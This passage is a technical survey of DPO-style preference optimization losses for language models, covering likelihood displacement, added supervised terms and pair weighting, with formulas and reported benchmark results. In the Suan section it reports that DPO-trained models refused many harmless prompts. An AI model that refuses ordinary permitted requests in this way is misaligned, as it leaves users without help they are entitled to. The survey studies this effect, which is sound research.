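$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=f(s_w-s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}=f_+(s_w)+f_-(s_l),\qquad s_i=\beta\rho_i$$

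Four methods use pointwise terms. KTO takes its asymmetric treatment of good and bad answers from prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains and losses. The others are Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and the "zero" version of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO-Zero). For one preferred and one dispreferred answer, their losses are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
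| KTO | $\lambda_w\,[1-\sigma(s_w-\kappa)]+\lambda_l\,[1-\sigma(\kappa-s_l)]$ |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\big(\rho_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(\rho_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)$ |

In KTO, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight good and bad answers, and $\kappa$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference. Cal-DPO combines a pairwise term with two pointwise terms that pull the log-ratios toward fixed values.

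We can compare DPO and NCA on two pairs of responses. The model already orders the first pair correctly by a wide gap, though both responses have low scores. It orders the second pair wrongly.

| Scores (preferred, dispreferred) | DPO: push on both answers | NCA: push up on preferred | NCA: push down on dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −5 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.003 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

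DPO concentrates on the second pair, while NCA pushes hardest on the preferred answer in the first, although that pair is already in the right order. Raising both scores in the first pair by 3.5, to 1.5 and −1.5, would leave the gap between them unchanged. DPO's loss would stay at 0.05, but NCA's would fall from 2.19 to 1.15 solely because the scores are higher overall.

That level doesn't indicate which answer is better. Unlike DPO, a pointwise loss doesn't cancel the prompt's $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it requires a common scale across prompts. If a prompt has two excellent answers, the loss still treats the slightly weaker one as bad and pushes its score down.

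Controlling the level is still useful. NCA and Cal-DPO push the preferred answer's score up when it drops below their target, even if the gap between it and the rejected answer's score is already wide. A controlled comparison at ICML 2026 found the choice between pairwise and pointwise objectives decisive (covered under comparisons of whole methods).

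## Falling probability of preferred answers, and supervised terms that resist it

Unlike pointwise losses, which depend on each answer's score, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. The earlier example pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, therefore has the same loss of 0.47 as a pair with −5 and −10, although the second pair's preferred answer has fallen to 1/148 of its reference probability.

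In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) named the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. A model's probabilities sum to one, so any probability the preferred and rejected answers lose in total must go to other answers. Whether displacement does harm depends largely on which answers gain that probability.

### Why both answers can lose probability

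A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If training could set each logit independently, a small DPO step could not lower the preferred answer's probability, because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ is +1 for the preferred token's logit, −1 for the dispreferred token's and 0 for all others. But the logits of different answers depend on shared parameters, so a step that separates two similar answers also changes the logits of related answers.

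Take three one-word answers to a question: "No" (preferred), "Never" (dispreferred) and "Yes". Each has a vector, and its logit is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step on that state moves it along the difference between the first two vectors, here (0.5, 0). With made-up vectors, one step gives:

| Answer | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
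|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −0.75 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +0.50 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The step succeeds by DPO's standard because it widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 0.25. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer, because its vector points in the direction that separates the other two.

When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Many of the preference pairs contained two very similar refusals, so the loss lowered the probability of one in favor of the other, and compliant answers gained probability.

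They also proposed a score for finding such pairs before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers. Removing the highest-scoring pairs reduced the damage. This filter can catch pairs with different wording but nearly the same representation, which a comparison of the texts would miss.

### Pushing down answers that are already unlikely

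Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of a token $y_l$ by gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the logit of each token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\big(\pi_v-\mathbb{1}[v=y_l]\big)$$

The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one. With $\eta=1$, the new probabilities are 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The top token gains 9 percentage points, but less than 1 of those comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, although neither was rejected.

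In a DPO pair, the upward push on the preferred answer offsets this effect while the two answers share the same preceding text. After they diverge, the loss has no preferred token to push up in the contexts where the rejected tokens appear. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, as answers written by another model often are. DPO's weight depends only on the gap between log-ratios, so it does not shrink just because an answer has become improbable.

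The two mechanisms would move the lost probability to different places. Similar representations can shift it to an answer with the opposite meaning, while squeezing concentrates it on the answer that was already most likely. Squeezing can be harmless if that answer is good.

### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined where in the answers the fall occurs. They trained three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and computed the log-ratio of every token. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in an answer was typically around −10. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 divides the probability of the whole answer by about 22,000.

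Their summary statistics allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the fall is in the other two models. On Mistral 7B Instruct, 4.9 percent of tokens had log-ratios low enough to count as outliers, and these account for 68 percent of the net fall. On OLMo 7B, 1.8 percent of tokens account for a similar share. Many of the outliers are line breaks, punctuation, common words such as "the" and word fragments.

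This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while lowering the log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. A model that has learned to start new paragraphs in different places may assign a preferred answer a far lower probability, even if it would still generate similar content. But the end-of-text token is also an outlier, and a large change in its probability can alter the length of every answer.

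### A penalty for falling below the reference

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, puts a penalty inside the link function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

If the preferred answer is at least as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one still give a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 now give 2.13, because the penalty of 25 reduces the gap from 5 to −20. When the preferred answer is less probable than under the reference model, the gradient on its log-probability is $1+\lambda$ times as large in magnitude as the gradient on the rejected answer's.

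Pal and colleagues designed the penalty for pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a math problem with one changed number. Training on such pairs with DPO can lower the probability of the many tokens the two answers share. The penalty doesn't constrain the rejected answer, so the model can still reduce the loss by pushing that answer's probability close to zero.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, hold both answers near the reference instead. For each pair, their loss is

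$$-\log\sigma(\ell_w-\ell_l+\tau)+\beta\sum_{i\in\{w,l\}}\log\cosh\frac{\rho_i}{2}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the trained model's log-probability of an answer. The second term pulls each log-ratio towards zero. Its gradient coefficient is $\beta\,(\sigma(\rho_i)-\tfrac12)$, which never exceeds $\beta/2$ in size, so an answer far from the reference can't dominate a batch. The constant $\tau$ has the opposite sign to SimPO's margin and makes the push on a pair fade sooner.

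After safety training of Gemma 2 9B, the likelihood of preferred answers fell sharply under DPO and under SafeDPO, a variant with a safety-dependent margin, while Suan's regularizer kept it near the reference model's level. Averaged over eight model families, DPO resisted harmful prompts best but also refused many harmless ones and wrote worse answers. Suan came close to DPO's safety without either problem. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan but ran the other methods at published defaults, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They did vary $\beta$ for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, and Suan was still more helpful and refused fewer harmless prompts.

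DPO made these models refuse too much, whereas Razin and colleagues' model refused too little. The same loss can cause both, because where the probability goes depends on how the answers in the pairs differ.

### Adding supervised training to the loss

The most common remedy is to add the SFT term from the general formula, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Some versions divide the log-probability by the answer's length. Unlike DPOP's penalty, the SFT term stays active when the preferred answer is above its reference probability. It also keeps its full weight as the DPO gradient shrinks, so its share of the training signal grows as the model learns to separate preferred from rejected answers.

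Pang and colleagues (2024) used a length-averaged SFT term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their model writes several solutions to each problem, and those that reach the correct final answer become the preferred ones. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 70B Chat solved 73.1 percent of the test problems with the SFT term and 61.8 percent without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a similar term, with a coefficient of 0.2, to DPO with $\beta=0.1$. The Llama 3 developers also removed special formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because these tokens occur in both answers and the loss would raise the same token's probability in one and lower it in the other.

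The effect of an SFT coefficient depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. At the start of DPO training with $\beta=0.1$, the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability has a weight of $\beta/2=0.05$. An SFT coefficient of 0.2 is four times as large as this weight if the loss is summed, but only about 1/75 as large if the loss is averaged over 300 tokens. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, deliberately leave out the averaging to keep the two terms on the same scale. They train vision-language models on the models' own answers, so their SFT term resembles rejection sampling, in which a model imitates the best of its own samples.

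### Preserving the pair's total: N-DPO

Im and colleagues object that an SFT term pushes the preferred answer up whether or not its probability has fallen. Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalized DPO and adds a penalty on changes in the two answers' combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

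Suppose both answers start with a mean token probability of 0.5. If training brings the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, their sum is unchanged and the penalty is zero, so the model can learn the preference by shifting probability from one answer to the other. If training instead brings them to 0.45 and 0.30, the sum falls by a quarter and the penalty is $0.083\lambda$.

Im and colleagues justify the penalty as conserving probability mass. That would be accurate if the penalty used raw probabilities, but $\bar\pi$ is a geometric mean over tokens, and these means don't sum to one over all answers. Keeping the sum of these means constant for a preference pair limits large changes in likelihood, but it doesn't guarantee that other answers keep their probability.

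They also argue that the penalty acts mainly on improbable tokens, because the gradient of a log-probability contains the factor $1/\pi$. Improbable tokens do receive most of the correction, but no single token can receive an arbitrarily large one, because the gradient's numerator also shrinks with $\pi$. The gradient with respect to a token's own logit is $1-\pi$, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99.

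The table compares N-DPO with the two older remedies. The benchmark average covers seven tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

| Model and measure | Before | DPO | DPO + SFT | DPOP | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, LC win rate | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, benchmarks | 64.9 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, LC win rate | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
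| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, benchmarks | 68.2 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| OLMo 7B SFT, LC win rate | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| OLMo 7B SFT, benchmarks | 61.5 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, but it differs from DPO in more than the penalty. It also normalizes for length, and Im and colleagues selected a learning rate for it that was about three times DPO's on every model.

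Their test with $\lambda=0$, which leaves length-normalized DPO, isolates the penalty's effect better. Adding the penalty raised the LC win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. These gains are small next to an unexplained 4.4-point discrepancy in N-DPO's score on Llama, which is 25.0 in the main comparison and 29.4 in this test, although its AlpacaEval 1 score is the same in both. The penalty probably helps a little, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

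N-DPO's effect on displacement also varied between models. On Llama, preferred answers kept roughly their original likelihood, and the extreme token log-ratios shrank. On Mistral, the average token log-ratio was lower under N-DPO (−0.48) than under DPO (−0.30), and the outliers were lower too. N-DPO still scored higher on Mistral in both chat and benchmarks, so less displacement can't explain that gain.

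Adding the same penalty to SimPO had mixed results. It raised the LC win rate on OLMo from 5.2 to 8.7 but lowered it slightly on the other two models. The benchmark average rose by 2.6 points on Llama and fell by 4.1 on OLMo.

### SLIME's terms, removed one at a time

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and put separate terms on the two answers. Write $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the average token log-probabilities, $\ell_t$ for the log-probability of token $t$, and $\Delta=\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l$. The loss for one pair is

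$$-\lambda_w\bar\ell_w+\lambda_l\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in y_l}\big[\text{softplus}(-\ell_t-\delta)^p\big]+\lambda_d\max(0,m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

The first part is an SFT term. The second stops tokens of the rejected answer from becoming extremely improbable. Its $\text{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$. With the published $\delta=1.25$ and $p=2.5$, the bracket is 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.90 and about 27 for one with a probability of 0.007. The third part pushes the answers apart until the per-token gap reaches the hard margin $m_h=1.5$, and it pushes less strongly from around the soft margin $m_s=1$.

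Afanasyev and Iov removed each component in turn on Gemma 3 4B:

| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SLIME, complete | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| without the term on the preferred answer | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| without the term on the rejected answer | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing SLIME's SFT term lowered its scores the most, to about DPO's level. The differences on Arena-Hard are close to the benchmark's error of about ±1 point, and all the results come from a single random seed. DPO and SimPO ran at fixed settings. On Llama 3.2 3B, SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (5.49 against 4.92) but lower on Arena-Hard (9.7 against 11.1).

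The test can't show that the SFT term works by preventing displacement. Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned pretrained models with SFT on a third of UltraFeedback, then used the rest for preference training. The SFT term therefore also trained the models to imitate new preferred answers, twice as many as in the initial SFT. A control with further SFT followed by DPO would separate the effect of this extra training from that of preventing displacement.

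### Where the SFT term helps and where it costs chat quality

Tasks with strict output formats provide some of the strongest evidence for an SFT term. In Chen and Yuille (2026), *Agentic-DPO*, the preferred answer is an expert's next action, such as a call to a search tool, and the dispreferred answer is a wrong action that the model itself proposed in the same situation. The table gives accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, averaged over three seeds:

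| Training | Qwen3.5 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the same actions in varied formats | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Preference training without an SFT term | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Preference training with an SFT term ($\lambda=0.5$) | 90.9 | 76.5 |

Without the supervised term, preference training was about ten points worse than SFT alone. Both models scored zero when preference training was run without the initial SFT stage, because none of their actions had a valid format.

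Chen and Yuille prove that, at the start of training and with rejected actions sampled from the reference policy, the preference and SFT gradients point in the same direction on average, with weights $\beta/2$ and $\lambda$. At the reported $\beta=0.008$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the SFT term supplies over 99 percent of the combined gradient. Removing this term therefore removes most of the initial training signal as well as the protection against displacement.

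In general chat, by contrast, Im and colleagues found that DPO with an SFT term had a lower LC win rate than plain DPO on every model. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding such a term reduced chat quality in *RainbowPO* (covered in the section on that paper). The quality of the preferred answers may explain the difference. A verified solution or an expert's tool call is usually better than what the model would write. The preferred answer in UltraFeedback is only the better of two answers from other models, and an instruction-tuned model may already write better ones. DPO can still learn from such a pair because the difference between the answers shows which qualities to strengthen, but an SFT term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer even when its own would be better.

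This explanation fits the Mistral and Llama results but not all the evidence. OLMo 7B SFT is a much weaker model with more to gain from imitation, yet adding the SFT term lowered its LC win rate below its starting value. SLIME's term appeared to help on the same dataset. The strength of the term may explain the difference, but SLIME applies a coefficient of 0.1 to the token average, while Im and colleagues don't give theirs. Their Llama result may also be unreliable, because the model with the SFT term scores 76.4 on AlpacaEval 1 in one table and 93.5 in another. The fall to 4.1 may come from a poor run or setting.

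The source of the answers also varies with the task in these experiments. Pang and colleagues trained on the model's own solutions and still gained from an SFT term, so the benefit isn't limited to answers from elsewhere. But in tool calls and math solutions, unlike in chat, one wrong token can make the whole output fail. None of these comparisons separates the explanations, because none varies the coefficient on one dataset for both a strict task and open-ended chat.

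### Damage to answers outside the pairs

Other correct answers can lose probability even when an SFT term keeps the preferred answers from doing so. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5 4B on 549 synthetic pairs about financial filings, using length-normalized DPO ($\beta=0.5$) and an averaged SFT term ($\lambda=0.5$). The training updated a small set of added weights and was run with eight random seeds. Yuan tested three tasks with strict formats: extracting fields from a filing, writing a tool call, and routing a query by choosing one of five labels.

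| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.8 | 95.2 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.8 | 63.6 | −1.47 |

The probability of the preferred answers in the training pairs barely changed. At least 96 percent of the gap between the preferred and rejected scores came from lowering the probability of the rejected answers, which fell to about a millionth of its original value per token. The scaled gap reached about 7, but only about 3 when Yuan applied the same trained weights to the base model without the 4-bit compression used in training.

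Routing got worse in two ways. The model invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" in about 20 percent of cases partway through training, though this later fell to 11 percent. The share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, from 15 to 26 percent. More than a quarter of the accuracy loss occurred within the first 20 of 180 steps, when the scaled gap was still below 1.

These results don't show that suppressing rejected answers caused the damage. The study has no run without the SFT term, which may have contributed. At a scaled gap of 7, the DPO term's weight on a pair is about 0.0005, compared with 0.5 for the SFT term, so late training was almost entirely imitation of the preferred answers. About 69 percent of those answers were prose of roughly 200 words, which is poor training for a task that requires a single label. None of the pairs covered routing. Extraction also had no pairs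 and survived, but its test items shared companies and filing sections with the training data.

### When a falling probability is harmless

Some fall is unavoidable if SFT has already taught the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

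Any change to the model's distribution, even an improvement, makes this negative. Preferred answers aren't exact samples from the reference, but SFT on them brings the reference's distribution close to theirs. The more thoroughly a model has learned the preferred answers beforehand, the less we can infer about quality from a fall in their likelihood.

The fall is also harmless when the probability goes to other good answers, since a user doesn't need the model to reproduce one particular 300-token text. In Im and colleagues' runs, plain DPO raised the LC win rate of all three models by 2.9 to 5.5 points even though it displaced preferred answers. The benchmark averages fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points in the same runs, so an evaluation based only on a chat score can miss a decline in other abilities.

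Yuan's extraction task shows more directly that a fall can be harmless. Correct answers lost 0.10 to 0.23 in log-probability per token, while incorrect alternatives in the same format lost 0.34 to 0.47. The correct answers therefore became more likely relative to the incorrect ones, and accuracy stayed the same. Comparing a correct answer with plausible wrong ones is thus more informative than tracking its likelihood alone.

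A fall in the preferred answer's probability is dangerous when the probability moves to an answer with the opposite meaning, as in the refusal experiment, or when the task accepts only one exact output and another becomes more likely. Sampling from the trained model can reveal both problems, provided the scoring separates real errors from changes in form. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 62 percent under strict text matching, because the model had started to write "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". It was 99 percent when the scoring accepted both forms.

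## Weighting pairs, prompts and tokens

Some DPO variants change how much each pair, prompt or token counts, whereas most remedies for a falling probability add a term to the loss. DPO's gradient already weights each pair by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the scaled gap, so pairs in the wrong order count most. Another weight helps only if it adds information that the gap lacks, such as how much people disagree about a prompt or how much better the preferred answer is.

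### Inside or outside the link function

A factor $\phi$ inside the logistic link gives the loss $-\log\sigma(\phi z)$, and a weight $w$ outside it gives $-w\log\sigma(z)$. The push that widens the gap is $\phi\,\sigma(-\phi z)$ in the first case and $w\,\sigma(-z)$ in the second:

| Scaled gap $z$ | DPO | $w=2$ | $\phi=2$ | $w=0.5$ | $\phi=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
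| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The two placements have the same effect at the start of training. Once the gap reaches 2, however, a pair with $\phi=2$ gets a smaller push than a pair with $\phi=0.5$. A large $\phi$, like a large $\beta$, speeds up training on the pair at first but ends it sooner. An outside weight $w$ has the same effect as putting $w$ copies of the pair in the dataset.

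The placement also affects where training ends. If 80 percent of people prefer one answer to another, DPO's best scaled gap is 1.39. An outside weight doesn't change this gap, but an inside weight of $\phi=2$ halves it to 0.69 and $\phi=0.5$ doubles it to 2.77.

### MallowsPO: prompts on which people disagree

People agree on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" but not on the best city to live in. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, model this difference with a dispersion $d(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each prompt. They start from the Mallows model, in which every prompt has a central ranking of answers and the probability of any other ranking falls with its distance from the central one:

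$$P(\text{ranking})\;\propto\;d(x)^{\,\text{distance from the central ranking}}$$

If the distance is the sum of squared differences in rank, the probability of preferring an answer to the one ranked just below it is $\sigma(-2\log d(x))$. This is 0.92 for $d=0.3$ and 0.55 for $d=0.9$. Putting DPO's implicit reward in place of the rank gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\phi(x)\,z\big),\qquad \phi(x)=-2\log d(x)$$

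The factor is inside the link, and DPO is the special case $d(x)=0.61$ for every prompt.

The dispersion isn't observed directly, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. If $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the two answers and $n$ is the vocabulary size, their estimate of $-\log d(x)$ is proportional to $-\log(\bar H/\log n)$, which is zero when every token is equally likely and grows without limit as the text becomes predictable. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this factor is 2.5 at an average entropy of 1 and 4.1 at an entropy of 0.2, so dividing the entropy by five raises the factor by only about 65 percent. Entropy also measures more than disagreement, since it can be high when there are many ways to word an answer that everyone accepts.

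*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes the small factor on open-ended prompts as a protection against overfitting. This is true early in training, when a small $\phi$ makes the updates small. But a small $\phi$ also keeps the updates going for longer, so after many epochs on pairs whose labels never conflict, the open-ended prompts would end up with the wider gaps.

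Chen and colleagues report that adding the factor to other offline methods raised the LC win rate of Llama 3 Instruct by nearly 2 points. That is slightly more than the largest run-to-run deviation that Zhou and colleagues measured, though Chen and colleagues repeated their runs with several seeds. *RainbowPO*, which shares an author with *MallowsPO*, tests the factor inside a combined loss.

### β-DPO: adapting beta to the gap

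*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the best $\beta$ depends on how different the two answers are. The paper compared human-labeled pairs of similar answers with pairs in which a small SFT model had written the rejected answer. On the similar pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent. On the pairs that differed widely in quality, a larger $\beta$ tended to help.

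Their method therefore raises $\beta$ when the gap is wide:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar M$ is the mean scaled gap in the current batch, computed with the base value $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is its running average. With $\beta_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $M_0=1$, a batch with a mean gap of 2 gets a $\beta$ of 0.15, and a batch with a mean gap of 0 gets 0.05. The method also trains on only 80 percent of each batch, favoring pairs whose gap is close to the running average. A very wide gap suggests that the model would learn little more from the pair, and a strongly negative gap suggests that the pair is mislabeled.

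The two parts contributed about equally on average across the two models for which Wu and colleagues give complete results. The table shows win rates on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues:

| Training | 410M model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| with adaptive $\beta$ | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| with filtering | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| with both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

The gains are nearly additive. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral Instruct from 21.0% to 23.6% and that of Llama 3 Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4%. Applied to SimPO, it added 2.0 and 1.7 points.

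Giving each pair its own $\beta$ made results worse. When 40 percent of the pairs had a wide difference in quality, DPO won 29.2 percent of comparisons, the batch version 34.9 and the per-pair version 16.8. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which receive extreme values of $\beta$. The formula can also produce a negative $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $M_0=1$, a pair with a scaled gap of −0.5 gets a $\beta$ of −0.05, and training would then push its answers further in the wrong direction unless the code sets a lower limit on $\beta$.

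The rule also depends on how the gap is scaled. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reproduced β-DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The resulting model's answers won only 8.7 percent of comparisons with DPO's and were more than twice as long. However, the paper's formula uses the gap before multiplication by $\beta_0=0.05$, so $\beta$ reacts 20 times as strongly as under the original rule at the same $\alpha$. A batch whose unscaled mean gap is 5 below average lowers $\beta$ to its floor of 0.001, while the original rule would lower it only from 0.05 to 0.0475. The poor result may therefore be due more to this scaling than to a flaw in β-DPO.

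### WPO: making old data resemble the model's own

WPO applies its weight outside the link. The weight addresses the mismatch between the answers in a fixed dataset, which other models may have written, and those the current model would produce. In principle, one can correct an average over another model's samples by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO keeps only the numerator of this ratio, the probability under the current model.

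The probability of a whole answer is too small to use directly as a weight. At 0.5 per token, a 300-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-90}$, so WPO averages over tokens first. As a simplified example, if the averages for the two answers are 0.8 and 0.5, the pair's weight is their product, 0.4. At $z=0$, the pair then gets a push of 0.20 instead of 0.50, and the push still fades at the same gap as under DPO.

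Unlike DPO's own weight, this one also limits the squeezing effect, because it shrinks as the rejected answer becomes improbable. But an excellent answer from a stronger model may get a low weight because the current model would not have written it. Zhou and colleagues' gain of 3.8 points over DPO on Mistral suggests that the benefits outweighed this drawback on UltraFeedback.

### Ratings as margins and targets

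A preference label doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. Many datasets include this information as ratings, and Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive three losses that use the rating gap $\Delta_{\hat r}$, the preferred answer's rating minus the other's. The losses for one pair are:

| Loss | Formula | Role of the rating gap |
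|---|---|---|
| Ratings DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(z-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}\big)$ | margin |
| Ratings IPO | $\big(z-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}-\tfrac12\big)^2$ | target |
| Maximum-likelihood version | $-\log\sigma(z)+\tfrac{1}{2V}(\Delta_{\hat r}-z)^2$ | target, alongside DPO |

A target, unlike a margin, also pulls the gap back if it grows too wide. Smaller values of $\beta_1$ and $V$ reflect more trust in the ratings and give them more influence. Ratings DPO has the same loss as ODPO with a linear offset, but Viano and colleagues derive it by adding the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective. The squared term in the third loss is the method from *Robust Preference Optimization*, which trains the implicit reward gap to match a reward model's. NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimization also matches the two gaps, but compares them as preference probabilities.

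Ratings help most, in theory, when rewards differ widely. With a reward gap of 10, the worse answer wins about one comparison in 22,000, so a dataset of ordinary size can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 15. A rating measures the gap directly. For $N$ pairs and rewards of at most $R$, Viano and colleagues prove that the shortfall of Ratings DPO from the optimal policy is at most of the order

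$$\sqrt{C\,\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\hat r}\}},\qquad E_{\text{DPO}}\propto\frac{R^2e^{4R}}{N}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the answers a policy might give and $E_{\hat r}$ is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Accurate ratings thus remove the exponential term, and inaccurate ones leave DPO's bound in place. But the guarantee requires setting $\beta_1=\beta E_{\hat r}/E_{\text{DPO}}$, and neither error is known in practice. It promises that a safe level of trust exists, not that a user will find it.

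Viano and colleagues trained three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and compared them with GPT-4 on two benchmarks. Ratings DPO was best in three of the six comparisons, the maximum-likelihood version in two and NVIDIA's loss in one. Methods that used only preferences or only ratings did worse.

The settings weaken this comparison. Ratings DPO used $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$. If the ratings equal the true reward, its optimal policy is the same as DPO's at $\beta=0.05$, because $1/0.1+1/0.1=1/0.05$. The DPO baseline used $\beta=0.1$, which Liu and colleagues found too large on the same data, so part of the gain may come from Ratings DPO's looser constraint. In the maximum-likelihood version, $V=0.01$ makes the initial push from a rating gap of 1 equal to 100, compared with 0.5 from the preference label. The loss is therefore nearly a pure regression on ratings, and its lead over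 the rating-only method may come partly from a learning rate ten times as high.

Viano and colleagues tested the effect of trusting bad ratings by swapping the two ratings in up to 30 percent of pairs while keeping the preference labels. Ratings DPO barely changed at $\beta_1=1/10$ but deteriorated quickly at $\beta_1=1/40$, which places more trust in the ratings. For a rating gap of 2, the swap changes a pair's initial weight from 0.88 to 0.12 at the first setting and from 0.9997 to 0.0003 at the second. The second setting therefore removes pairs with swapped ratings from training almost entirely, while the other pairs need a log-ratio gap of 80 before their weight drops to one half. Random noise in the ratings had a similar effect.

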